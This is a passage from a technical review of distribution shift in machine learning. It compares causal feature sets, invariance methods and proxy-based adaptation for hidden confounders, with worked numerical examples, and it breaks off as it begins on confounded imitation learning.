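Bellot and van der Schaar point out that something else stays constant. At the causal slope, the average product of $x_2$ and the prediction error is −3 in both environments, and no other slope makes the two averages equal. Up to a constant factor, this average is the gradient of the squared error, which ERM drives to zero overall and IRM in each environment. Their own method asks only that gradients be equally large across environments:

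$$\text{mean loss}+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e(G_e)$$

where $G_e$ is the average squared size of the gradient in environment $e$. A large $\lambda$ can recover the causal solution if the environments differ enough to single it out. The method can also protect against changes in $c$ if $c$ already differed between the training environments. In a simulation where its mean was 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, the error stayed stable up to a mean of 5.

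Bellot and van der Schaar compared accuracy on new data in three medical tasks.

| Task | ERM | IRM | Equal gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia from chest X-rays | 52.4% | 58.6% | 66.7% |
| Parkinson's disease from speech | 62.9% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Five-year survival with heart failure | 75.3% | 75.7% | 79.9% |

These gains are evidence that looking for invariance can help, but the researchers arranged two of the three shifts. In the X-ray task, one hospital supplied 80% to 90% of the pneumonia cases in training and only 10% in the test. In the heart failure task, the researchers removed the patients' ages from the data and picked studies with different age distributions. The speech task had only about 120 training examples, and the difference between the results for IRM and equal gradients is within the noise.

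### Sorting the causes of diabetes

Nastl and Hardt used shifts that were not designed to favour any method. Their data are tables of survey answers, administrative records and hospital records. The tasks include predicting income, unemployment, voting, food stamp receipt and death in hospital. Fourteen of them come from TableShift, a benchmark that divides each dataset into a training domain and a new domain, each made up of one or more environments.

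They sorted each task's features using published research, government guidance and advice from a medical practitioner. A feature is causal if it almost certainly affects the label and the label hardly affects it. The larger "arguably causal" set adds features that may both affect the label and be affected by it, and features that plausibly affect the label but might not. A feature is anti-causal if the label almost certainly affects it and not the reverse.

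The diabetes task has 25 features, and its domains are racial groups.

| Group | Number | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Education, former smoking, sex, marital status |
| Added in the arguably causal set | 13 | Obesity, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health and others |
| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, coronary heart disease, heart attack, stroke, health insurance |

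The strict set excludes obesity because insulin treatment can cause weight gain, and it excludes exercise and diet because a diagnosis gives people a reason to change their habits. It includes marital status because of research on marital stress. Insurance is classed as anti-causal because people with diabetes have more reason to buy it.

The strict rule excludes doubtful causes, but also obesity, one of the best-known risk factors for diabetes. The minimax argument applies only when the features include all the direct causes, so a poor result for these four features is not a counterexample to it. For predicting death in hospital, the strict set has 5 of 7,491 features.

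### What happened in the new domains

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. They used boosted decision trees such as XGBoost, neural networks designed for tabular data, robust methods including DRO, and five causal methods including IRM and REx. They tuned each method for 50 trials and selected models by their accuracy on held-out data from the training domain.

In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature had the highest accuracy, up to error bars, in both the training domain and the new one. Models with the arguably causal set came second, and those with only the strict set came last. In 7 tasks, the models with only the strict set did little more than predict the more common label for everyone.

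In 7 tasks, accuracy fell significantly less in the new domain with all features than with the strict set of causal features, so a smaller drop was not a reason to prefer the causal models. The strict set had the smaller drop only for death in hospital, where its model was perfectly invariant but useless to a doctor because it predicted the more common label for every patient.

The evidence against the broader set is weaker. In 15 of 16 tasks, accuracy dropped about as much with the arguably causal features as with all features. Someone who keeps every plausible cause and discards the rest may therefore lose little.

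The most surprising result was that adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them. Used alone, the anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domain, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

The specialised causal methods need at least two training domains, which eight tasks had. They did not beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight. Invariant causal prediction returned features in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it, as one would expect if few subsets of features had a stable relation to the label. Another algorithm classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is a result.

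Nastl and Hardt checked whether a few sorting mistakes could explain the findings by removing causal features one at a time, adding single features to the broader set and trying 500 random subsets per task. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. All of those subsets lacked the feature that records which skill the question tests, such as rounding, although that feature is surely a cause of the answer. Leaving it out may have helped because the difficulty of a skill depends on what a class has already covered, an effect modifier that the data may not capture.

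Nastl and Hardt question how often the theory's assumptions hold in tabular datasets like these, not the theory itself. They add that the finding would not surprise social scientists, because causal effects themselves vary from place to place. For example, smaller classes may have improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California.

### Why the extra features might help

Causal features may have done worse partly for reasons that don't involve hidden confounders. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) studies the smallest set of features that contains all the information in a table about a label. Under standard assumptions, this set consists of the label's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. Leaving out any of these features reduces accuracy however much data there is, whereas the error added by a redundant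 feature in a linear model is inversely proportional to the sample size. On 3,450 simulated tasks, restricting XGBoost to the ideal set reduced its error by a median of only 4%, compared with 35% for a simple linear method, so extra columns do little harm to boosted trees. The simulations used the same causal graph in training and test, so they explain the results in new domains only if those domains differ mildly.

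Nastl and Hardt similarly argue that if each domain is a reweighted version of the other, the best classifier for one is also the best for the other. That is true if the weights depend only on the features, which is covariate shift, but weights that also depend on the label can change which label is more likely for a given $x$.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the results to hidden confounding instead. In their account, the distribution of an unmeasured confounder differs between domains, and extra features help because they act as proxies for it. For instance, high blood pressure might carry information about a family history that the survey left out. In the linear system, most of the value of $x_1$ comes from the information it carries about $c$. Adding $x_1$ to $x_2$ cuts the least-squares error from 5.5 to 0.8, but if $c$ were measured, adding $x_1$ would cut it only from 1 to 0.5.

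They tested five training methods on some of the same tables with Nastl and Hardt's feature sets. The average accuracies in the new domains were:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

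Almost all of XGBoost's gain comes from the arguably causal features, many of which may be real causes. The remaining features, which are the most likely to be only proxies, add 0.3 points to XGBoost's accuracy and lower the accuracy of three other methods. The strict set may therefore do badly mainly because it omits measured causes, and less because it omits proxies for unmeasured ones.

The comparison between methods is less reliable than the comparison between feature sets. The main results are averages over five random choices of training settings, and the tuned results appear only in an appendix. With all features, REx was less accurate on its training domains (59.7%) than on the new ones, which suggests that poor settings reduced its accuracy.

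### Checking the evidence for hidden confounding

Reddy and colleagues measured four kinds of shift in eight datasets, found all four in every dataset, and concluded that hidden confounding is present. Hidden confounding would produce this pattern, but so would other changes. For example, two states may differ in their residents' ages and their food stamp rules. The features, the share of people who receive food stamps, and the relation between the features and receipt can then all differ, even if no unmeasured variable affects both the features and the label within either state. The researchers also obtained a list of possible confounders from GPT-4o, but it shows only that such variables are conceivable.

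The measurements contain an error. They use mutual information, $I(a;b)$, the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. If $e$ is the domain, $I(y;e\mid x)$ is zero when $P(y\mid x)$ is the same in every domain. A yes-or-no label has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, or 0.69 in the natural units that many programs use, and nothing can reduce it by more than that. Seven of the eight reported values lie between 1.88 and 2.13, which is above the limit in either unit.

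The values also conflict with the other columns of the same table. The information that features and label together give about the domain can be added up in either order:

$$I(x;e)+I(y;e\mid x)=I(y;e)+I(x;e\mid y)$$

For food stamps, the reported figures make the left side 2.23 and the right side 0.16. If the other three figures are right, $I(y;e\mid x)$ should be about 0.05. The same calculation gives values between 0.02 and 0.42 for the eight datasets, so $P(y\mid x)$ may well differ between domains, but by far less than the paper reports.

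The same identity exposes a problem in the theory. When the features cause the label, Reddy and colleagues claim two inequalities for a representation $\varphi$ of the features:

$$I(\varphi;e\mid y)\ge I(\varphi;e)\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(y;e)\ge I(y;e\mid\varphi)$$

The identity, with $\varphi$ in place of $x$, implies

$$I(\varphi;e\mid y)-I(\varphi;e)=I(y;e\mid\varphi)-I(y;e)$$

The first inequality makes this difference zero or more, and the second makes it zero or less, so both can hold only if it is zero. When the label causes the features, both inequalities are reversed, and again both can hold only if the difference is zero.

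From these inequalities the paper derives its Proposition 4.2, which breaks down the information that a prediction gives about the label:

$$I(y;\hat y)=I(\varphi;y\mid e)-I(\varphi;y\mid\hat y)$$

This is correct only if the features are exactly as informative about the label within domains as in the pooled data. That condition fails badly in the invented obesity example, which has two equally large populations, one with 10% smokers and one with 50%. Obesity raises everyone's risk of heart disease, and only the share of smokers differs between the populations, so the example meets the paper's conditions. In the pooled data, 9.2% of obese people and 8.7% of lean people have heart disease, a difference of about half a point. In the first population alone, the difference is 2.6 points. On average, obesity is more than 20 times as informative about heart disease when a person's population is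 known.

The claim that models must learn relationships specific to each environment instead of a single invariant one depends on the proposition, and therefore has no general proof. The simulation with Simpson's paradox still supports a weaker version of the claim. In it, IRM, REx and group DRO learned a slope with the wrong sign, as ERM did, while a linear model that also received summary statistics of $x$ for each environment recovered the right one. As of October 2026, the online version of the paper still contains the values near 2 and both inequalities.

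### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shift

Defenders of causal methods can also answer that the benchmarks are too easy. The dispute began with *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, and found that carefully tuned empirical risk minimisation (ERM) matched the best specialised methods on all of them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, reply that most popular benchmarks contain no shift that makes a spurious correlation harmful. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes that a model relies on such a correlation. In most of the benchmarks they audited, higher accuracy in the training domain went with higher accuracy in the new one, a pattern that disappears when those conditions hold.

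In the linear system, this amounts to testing without the column where $x_1$ rises. The model with all features would do best in every comparison, and the tests wouldn't show how it behaves when an effect of the label changes. *Spawrious* (2023) similarly criticizes a satellite image benchmark whose test images come from later years but don't reverse the correlations in the training data. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites the NICO++ project, which found that earlier image datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

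Results do change when the correlation reverses. In a set of coloured digits, colour usually indicates the correct label in two domains and the wrong one in a third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods do well in the first two and poorly in the third. But a specialised method may not help much when the correlation reverses. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), such methods beat ERM significantly only when the artificial correlation was extreme, and even then did much worse than a model trained without that correlation.

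The reply also has gaps. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit covered several image datasets and a collection of online comments, so it doesn't directly show that the 16 tables lack harmful shifts. Whether the two accuracies are positively linked also depends on how people train the models, not only on the dataset. In experiments from *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), wrong labels in the training data turned the link negative for coloured digits and satellite images. For the satellite images, it stayed positive if training stopped before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

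An average can also hide a harmful shift, as Salaudeen and colleagues found when they searched the chest X-rays for images on which the more accurate networks did worse. Running that search on the 16 tables would take little effort and would show whether models trained on all features predict poorly for some groups of people.

It would also be circular to dismiss every dataset where ERM wins, because causal methods could then never lose. The 16 tasks contain real differences between populations, so they are good evidence for using all the features if someone expects similar differences. Nastl and Hardt argue that supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets where those methods succeed.

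### A dataset that could decide

A decisive dataset would need an event that changes a non-causal relation but not the mechanism that produces the label. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. The features should include most of the direct causes, so that the causal model can do better than always predicting the more common label. Labels from after the event would show whether the change was large enough. A model trained on them should clearly outperform the model trained on all features before the event. To avoid circularity, researchers should choose the dataset by these criteria before they compare any methods.

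They should also record a suspected confounder and withhold it from the models. The causal model should predict better if the confounder has stayed the same and an effect of the label has changed, as in the column where $x_1$ rises. If the confounder has changed, the model with all features should predict better. Adding the confounder to the models' inputs afterwards would test Reddy and colleagues' explanation. If the extra features help mainly as proxies for the confounder, most of their advantage should disappear, but features that carry information about the label itself should remain useful.

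Nastl and Hardt name two candidates. The first is predicting which pneumonia patients would die outside hospital, but this can't be tested on the database with the asthma patients because everyone in it was an inpatient. The second is predicting deaths in hospital before and after a change of clinical information system. The second looks more promising because new software can change how staff record a patient's condition without changing what the patient dies of.

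## Stand-ins for the hidden variable and when to trust them

On the 16 tables, the extra features may have helped because they were proxies for unrecorded causes. Zuo and Wang use a small example to show when a proxy helps or hurts in a new population.

### One hidden cause and one proxy

The label has two causes, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and the data contain only $c_2$:

$$y=c_1+c_2+\varepsilon_y,\qquad x=c_1-c_2+\varepsilon_x$$

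The feature $x$ has no effect on $y$, but it reflects the hidden cause $c_1$. In training, the causes and the two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

A model that uses only $c_2$ does best by predicting $c_2$ itself. Its error is $c_1+\varepsilon_y$, so its expected squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. A model that also has $x$ can compute $x+c_2=c_1+\varepsilon_x$, a noisy measurement of $c_1$. The signal and the noise have the same variance, so the best guess of $c_1$ is half this sum. The prediction becomes $c_2+(x+c_2)/2$, and the error is

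$$\tfrac12 c_1-\tfrac12\varepsilon_x+\varepsilon_y$$

with an expected square of 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 1.5. The table shows what happens to the two models when something changes after training.

| Change in the new population | Visible effect on the features | Error without $x$ | Error with $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of $c_1$ rises by $d$ | Mean of $x$ rises by $d$ | 2 + d² | 1.5 + d²/4 |
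| Mean of $x$ rises by $d$ | Mean of $x$ rises by $d$ | 2 | 1.5 + d²/4 |
| Extra noise of variance d² in $c_1$ | Variance of $x$ rises by d² | 2 + d² | 1.5 + d²/4 |
| Extra noise of variance d² in $x$ | Variance of $x$ rises by d² | 2 | 1.5 + d²/4 |

When the mean of $c_1$ rises, the first model, which lacks $x$, misses the whole change and the second misses only half of it, so the proxy becomes more valuable. When $x$ becomes noisier, using the proxy makes predictions worse once $d^2/4$ exceeds 0.5, that is, once $d$ exceeds about 1.41. Whether the disturbance enters through $c_1$ or $x$ affects only the first model's error, because both have a weight of one half in the second model's error.

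A difference in the hidden cause's mean between training environments also undermines methods that search for a stable relation. Adding $x$ to the model halves the effect of this difference on the average label for given features, but doesn't remove it.

### Choosing features from unlabelled data

Zuo and Wang's method decides separately for each new environment which features to use:

1. Fit one model for each subset of the features, using the pooled training data.
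2. Summarise the features in each training environment, for example by their standard deviations and correlations.
3. Measure every model's error in every training environment.
4. Train a selector, such as a small decision tree, that takes a summary and picks the model with the lowest expected error.
5. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled cases and use the model that the selector picks, or a weighted average of the models.

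In the example, the variance of $x$ minus the variance of $c_2$ is useful for deciding when to drop $x$. This difference is 2 in the training data. It stays at 2 if the mean of $c_1$ changes or if $c_2$ gets noisier, because extra noise in $c_2$ raises both variances equally. Extra noise in $x$ raises the difference by d², so for the two models above, the right rule is to drop $x$ when the difference exceeds 4.

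Zuo and Wang simulated these three kinds of change, with $d$ between 0 and 4 and 20 training environments for each kind. The average squared error was 2.11 for their method, 2.29 for always using $x$ and 3.38 for never using it. By our calculation, picking the better of the two fixed models every time would have given about 2.09, so working without the labels raised their method's error by only about 0.02.

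It did worse when it had less to learn from. Without any shifts in training, it could not learn when to drop $x$, and its error was 2.42, the same as for always keeping $x$. With only five training environments per kind of change and very noisy training labels, its error was 2.80, compared with 2.49 for always keeping $x$.

Dropping a noisy proxy also wastes information. When $x$ has extra noise of variance $d^2$, the best weight for $x+c_2$ is $1/(2+d^2)$, which never reaches zero. At $d=2$, this weight would give an error of 1.83, compared with 2 for dropping $x$ and 2.5 for keeping the old weight of one half. A contextual predictor, whose coefficients all vary with the summary, can approximate this weighting, and its error in the main simulation was 1.81. But it has more to learn, and with eight irrelevant features added, its error rose to 3.02, compared with 2.15 for the selector. Without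 shifts in training, the errors were 3.45 and 2.42.

### Two shifts with the same trace

The rows of the table form pairs that look identical in unlabelled data, because extra noise in $c_1$ and extra noise in $x$ produce the same joint distribution of $c_2$ and $x$. At $d=2$, keeping $x$ is better if the noise is in $c_1$ (an error of 2.5 instead of 6), and dropping $x$ is better if the noise is in $x$ (2 instead of 2.5). No method can make both choices correctly from the features alone, however many cases it has.

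Zuo and Wang prove that, in linear systems like this one, the means and covariances of the features are enough to choose the best subset if shifts that change them in the same way also have the same effect on the label's mean and its covariance with the features. Only a hidden cause can break this condition, because a shift in a recorded feature shows up in that feature. In simulations of both pairs, the method's error was between those of the two fixed models.

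Wrongly dropping $x$ adds much more error than wrongly keeping it, though. If the probability that the disturbance is in $c_1$ is $p$, the expected error is $2+pd^2$ without $x$ and $1.5+d^2/4$ with it. Keeping $x$ therefore gives the lower expected error whenever $p$ is at least a quarter, regardless of $d$. Knowledge of the setting can help to judge $p$. For example, if a hospital has just replaced the machine that measures $x$, the disturbance is probably in $x$. A few labelled cases could also show where the disturbance is, since when $d=2$ the model without $x$ has an error of 6 if the disturbance is in $c_1$ and 2 if it is in $x$.

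### Bicycle rentals and incomes

Zuo and Wang tried the method on two real datasets. The first contains hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012, with four weather features and each day as an environment. The second contains 1.66 million American census records from 2018, with the logarithm of income as the label and each state as an environment.

| Method | Squared error, rentals | Squared error, income |
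|---|---|---|
| Least squares on all features | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | not run |
| Zuo and Wang's method | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

Invariant causal prediction accepted no set of features on the rental data and predicted the average for every case. Zuo and Wang's method had about 4% less error than least squares, and the contextual predictor had 13% less. All four weather features plausibly affect how many people cycle, so the gain doesn't show that the method can distinguish a reliable proxy from a broken one. Cross-validation also selected a weighted average of models over a single subset every time, so some of the gain may come from adjusting coefficients.

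On the income data, the method's error was 0.4% lower than least squares' and 0.2% lower than anchor regression's. Both differences are much smaller than the variation between groups of states (about 0.02). The more important result is for Alaska, where the contextual predictor's error was 24.11 when it used a fixed summary of each state instead of a learned one, because Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states. Zuo and Wang's method had an error of 0.89 there, and least squares had 0.78.

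### Working out how the hidden variable moved

Zuo and Wang's method needs training environments in which the proxy fails. Other methods assume that the proxy's relation to the hidden variable never changes, and use the proxy to calculate how the hidden variable has shifted. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, suggest using a patient's home region as a proxy for income. We can add such a proxy to the bookshelf example.

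Suppose that in the training town, 90% of people in a high social position and 30% of people in a low one live in the north, and the rest live in the south. Nobody records social position. The survey then shows the following.

| Training town | Share of all residents | Share of all residents who are in this group and have gum disease |
|---|---|---|
| Many shelves, north | 39% | 8.7% |
| Many shelves, south | 11% | 4.3% |
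| Few shelves, north | 21% | 7.8% |
| Few shelves, south | 29% | 14.2% |

Write the first column as a matrix $A$ and the second as a matrix $B$, with a row for each shelf count and a column for each district. Then

$$A^{-1}B=\begin{pmatrix}0.39&0.11\\0.21&0.29\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.087&0.043\\0.078&0.142\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.185&-0.035\\0.135&0.515\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0.2 and 0.5, which are the risks of gum disease in the two positions. The row vectors that the matrix only rescales are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), which are the shares of each position living in the north and south. We can recover these risks and shares from the survey, even though it didn't record position, because shelves, district and disease are unrelated among people in the same position. $A$ and $B$ are therefore each a sum of two simple patterns, one per position, and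 the only difference is that in $B$ each pattern is multiplied by that position's risk. The calculation doesn't show which position is which, but the predictions don't depend on that.

The remaining steps adapt the model to the poorer town, where only shelf counts are available:

1. In the training town, 78% of people with many shelves live in the north. Inverting the matrix of district shares means solving $0.9p+0.3(1-p)=0.78$, so 80% of them have a high position. The same step gives 20% for people with few shelves.
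2. The share of people with many shelves has fallen from 50% to 26%, and the share with few has risen from 50% to 74%. Let $r_H$ and $r_L$ be the factors by which the high and low positions have become more or less common. Then $0.8r_H+0.2r_L=0.26/0.5$ and $0.2r_H+0.8r_L=0.74/0.5$, so $r_H=0.2$ and $r_L=1.8$.
3. Multiplying the old weights by these factors and rescaling them gives the new risks, 41% for people with many shelves and 49% for people with few. Both are correct.

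In symbols, with $p$ for the training population and $q$ for the new one, the last step is

$$q(y\mid x)\propto\sum_c p(y\mid x,c)\,p(c\mid x)\,\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}$$

Correcting for covariate shift would leave the predictions at 26% and 44%. Correcting for label shift, even with the poorer town's true disease rate, would give 37% and 56%.

### What the calculation assumes

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues state four kinds of condition:

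- **A stable mechanism.** Among people with the same value of the hidden variable, the distribution of everything else is the same in both populations.
- **An informative proxy.** The matrix of proxy frequencies must be invertible, so the proxy needs at least as many values as the hidden variable. So does $x$.
- **Overlap.** Every hidden value in the new population also occurred in training.
- **A particular causal graph.** The proxy depends only on the hidden variable, and the features affect the label only through a recorded "concept".

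A concept might be a doctor's summary of a patient's raw measurements. The bookshelf example doesn't need a concept, because shelves don't affect gums. If they did, the analyst would need to record the concept that carries the effect and do the matrix calculation separately for each of its values. Most of these conditions can't be tested, because nobody observes the hidden variable.

### Skipping the hidden variable

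Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid estimating anything about the hidden variable. They look for a bridge function, which assigns a number to each proxy value so that averaging these numbers reproduces the risk. With $h_N$ and $h_S$ for the north and south, the training town gives two equations:

$$0.78h_N+0.22h_S=0.26,\qquad 0.42h_N+0.58h_S=0.44$$

The solution is $h_N=0.15$ and $h_S=0.65$. These values are further apart than the risks in the two districts, 27.5% and 46.25%, because the bridge corrects for the district being an imprecise measure of position. In a new town, the prediction for a given shelf count is the average of 0.15 and 0.65, weighted by the share of people with that many shelves who live in each district. Unlike the previous method, this requires district data from the new town.

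The extra data are useful when the link between position and shelves changes. The table shows our own calculation of the predicted risks for people with many and few shelves.

| New town | True risks | Shelf counts only | Bridge function with districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer | 41% / 49% | 41% / 49% | 41% / 49% |
| Shelves come with every flat | 35% / 35% | 26% / 44% | 35% / 35% |
| The well-off read on screens | 44% / 26% | 26% / 44% | 44% / 26% |
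| Free dental care | 20% / 20% | 26% / 44% | 26% / 44% |

In the middle two towns, half the people own many shelves, as in training, so the first method detects no change. The bridge function remains correct because it depends only on how position relates to district and to disease. Tsai and colleagues' formal assumptions exclude these two towns, so the bridge function can work in cases its guarantee doesn't cover. If the two methods disagree, the link between the feature and the hidden variable has probably changed. Neither method detects the free dental care, because it doesn't affect shelves or districts.

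Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies*, consider a new population where only the proxy is available. They estimate the effect of setting $x$ to a given value, which differs from predicting the outcome for people who already have that value. In the poorer town, 36% of people live in the north, so the bridge gives 0.36 × 15% + 0.64 × 65% = 47%. That would be the risk if someone handed out shelves at random, but it is the wrong prediction for people who have many shelves. Their proof allows the environment to affect $x$ directly, as in the town of fitted shelves.

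A weak proxy makes all these calculations very sensitive to small errors. If 62% of people in a high position and 58% of those in a low one lived in the north, the bridge values would be −265% and 485%. A one-point error in the estimated share of northerners would then change a prediction by 7.5 percentage points, compared with half a point before.

When $x$ affects the label and nobody has recorded a concept, Tsai and colleagues use several training environments instead. There must be at least as many environments as the hidden variable has values, and the environments must differ enough from one another. If the hidden variable is continuous, no finite number of environments is enough in general, but adding more should reduce the error if the relations are smooth.

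### Tests on simulations and X-rays

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues simulated a hidden subgroup that made up 10% of the training population and 90% of the new one. For high-dimensional data, where the matrix calculation becomes impractical, they inferred the subgroup with a neural network whose architecture follows the assumed causal graph.

| Method | AUROC, training population | AUROC, new population |
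|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Correction for covariate shift | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Correction for label shift | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Inferred subgroup | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Known subgroup | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Trained on the new population | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The method recovered about half of the lost performance. A version of the network that ignored the causal graph scored 0.67, no better than ordinary training, so the gain depended on assumptions that were true by construction. A continuous version of the matrix calculation did worse than ordinary training when the proxy was noisiest.

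In a similar simulation, Tsai and colleagues' bridge function performed almost equally well whatever the size of the subgroup. In three further simulations with several training environments and no concept, its AUROC was 0.88, 0.93 and 0.86, compared with 0.81, 0.92 and 0.85 for the best alternative in each.

Tsai and colleagues also ran a small test on chest X-rays, where the label was whether the radiologist's report contained no findings. They resampled the images to change the link between this label and the patient's sex, and used age as the proxy. When they used an embedding of the report as the concept, adaptation recovered much of the lost performance. But the label comes from the same report, so a hospital that had reports for its new X-rays could read the labels from them. The only realistic version of the test, which used no concept and trained on two environments, did no better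 than similar models without adaptation. They suspect that the environments were too few or too similar.

### One expert per hidden group

Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Out-of-distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, build the sum over hidden values directly into a neural network, called a mixture of experts:

$$\hat y(x)=\sum_i P(c=i\mid x)\,E_i(h(x))$$

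The layers $h$ turn the features into a representation that all experts share. Each expert $E_i$ predicts the label for one value of the hidden variable, and the weights $P(c=i\mid x)$, called the gate, determine how much each expert counts. In the bookshelf example, one expert would predict 20% and the other 50%. In the training town, the gate would weight these predictions by 0.8 and 0.2 for people with many shelves.

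If only the distribution of the hidden variable changes, the experts stay correct and only the gate needs new weights, which would be 0.31 and 0.69 in the poorer town. Prashant and colleagues argue that separating the experts from the gate captures differences between the groups better than feeding the inferred hidden variable to a single network as an extra input. Both designs still have to infer the hidden variable from proxies first, so they depend on much the same conditions as the matrix calculation.

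### When the proxy cannot tell hidden values apart

Real proxies often fail the invertibility condition. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* gives the example of an expert who inspects drones from several manufacturers and rates some of them the same although their quality differs. Hidden values that produce the same proxy distribution form a class, and the proxy can distinguish between classes but not between values in the same class.

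According to the paper, correct prediction is still possible if the training environments mix the classes in proportions that differ enough. Formally, the matrix of class shares, with one row per environment and one column per class, must have rank equal to the number of classes. This is easier to satisfy than the earlier conditions, which require the data to distinguish every hidden value.

To see how this works, suppose there are three social positions, and ignore shelves.

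| Position | Risk of gum disease | Share living in the north |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 90% |
| Middle | 40% | 30% |
| Low | 60% | 30% |

The middle and low positions form one lower class. In two training towns, 60% and 20% of people have a high position, and the rest are split equally between middle and low. The average risk in the lower class is therefore 50% in both towns, and the bridge values are again 15% and 65%. In a third town, 40% of people have a high position, 30% middle and 30% low, and 54% live in the north. The bridge correctly predicts an overall risk of 38%.

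Suppose that in a new town 20% of residents have a high position, 80% a low one and none a middle one. 42% of them live in the north, the same share as in the second training town, so the bridge predicts the same risk, 44%. The true risk is 52%. The paper lists outcome differences within one class as a failure case, but its formal conditions concern only the training environments, and this example satisfies them. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption, for example that the mix within each class stays the same in the new population.

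The paper's own method, PQAL, also chooses which cases to ask an expert about, focusing on environments where the proxy's distribution is most uncertain. It then adjusts the bridge function using a few labelled cases from the new population. The researchers tested it on five datasets, and in each they generated the hidden variable and the proxy themselves. The table gives squared errors at the largest shift.

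| Dataset | A few new labels, no proxy | Tsai and colleagues | PQAL | All available data from the new population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, continuous proxy | 0.73 | 1.09 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Simulated, discrete proxy | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Pictures of simple shapes | 1.26 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Premature infants | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| Census records | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

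PQAL had the lowest error of the three practical methods on every dataset, but Tsai and colleagues' method received no labels from the new population, so the comparison doesn't show how much handling imperfect proxies helped. The researchers could test the mixture of experts only on the discrete proxy, where its error was 0.47. That dataset suits it badly because the mixture assumes a few separate groups, while the hidden variable is continuous. On three of the five datasets, training with a few new labels and no proxy beat the bridge function without labels. When a proxy is this imprecise, labelling a few cases from the new population may be more useful than collecting the proxy for many.

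## Systems trained on people who know more than the data records

Most of the hidden variables so far, such as a patient's smoking or a resident's social position, describe the case to be predicted. A hidden variable can also describe the person who produced the data. A driver may brake because of something the recording doesn't show, and a rater may prefer an answer for a purpose nobody wrote down.

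### Watching an expert and acting alone

In imitation learning, a system learns to act by copying recorded demonstrations. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised training in which the features describe the situation and the label is the expert's action. The trained system then acts by itself, and its own earlier actions become part of its input.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with two boxes to show what can go wrong. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

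Let $c$ be the box with the prize and $x$ the box somebody opens. Anyone who watches the expert open box 1 can work out where the prize is:

$$P(c=1\mid x=1)=\frac{1\times\tfrac12}{1\times\tfrac12+0\times\tfrac12}=1$$

A learner that doesn't know $c$ has to pick at random. If it picks box 1 and applies the same formula to its own pick, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. The prediction is wrong because the formula uses the expert's probabilities of opening box 1, which are 1 when the prize is in box 1 and 0 when it is in box 2. The learner opens box 1 with probability one half in both cases, so the probabilities cancel and the chance of a prize stays at one half.

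Causal inference marks this difference by writing $do(x)$ for an action that somebody chooses without knowing $c$. Observing the expert's action changes the probability of $c$, but the learner's own choice of action does not, so $P(c\mid do(x))=P(c)$. The back-door formula that Landeiro and Culotta applied to tweets then gives the chance of finding a prize, $P(y\mid do(x))$, by weighting each possible location by its original probability of one half. More recordings would not help, because each one shows somebody who knew where the prize was.

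### Getting stuck on the wrong choice

Feedback might be expected to correct the mistake, but it can be too weak. Ortega and colleagues extend the example to a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Before anyone pulls an arm, each has a 20% chance of being the best. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities after one pull:

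| Who pulled the arm | Chance it is the best arm, no payout | Chance it is the best arm, payout |
|---|---|---|
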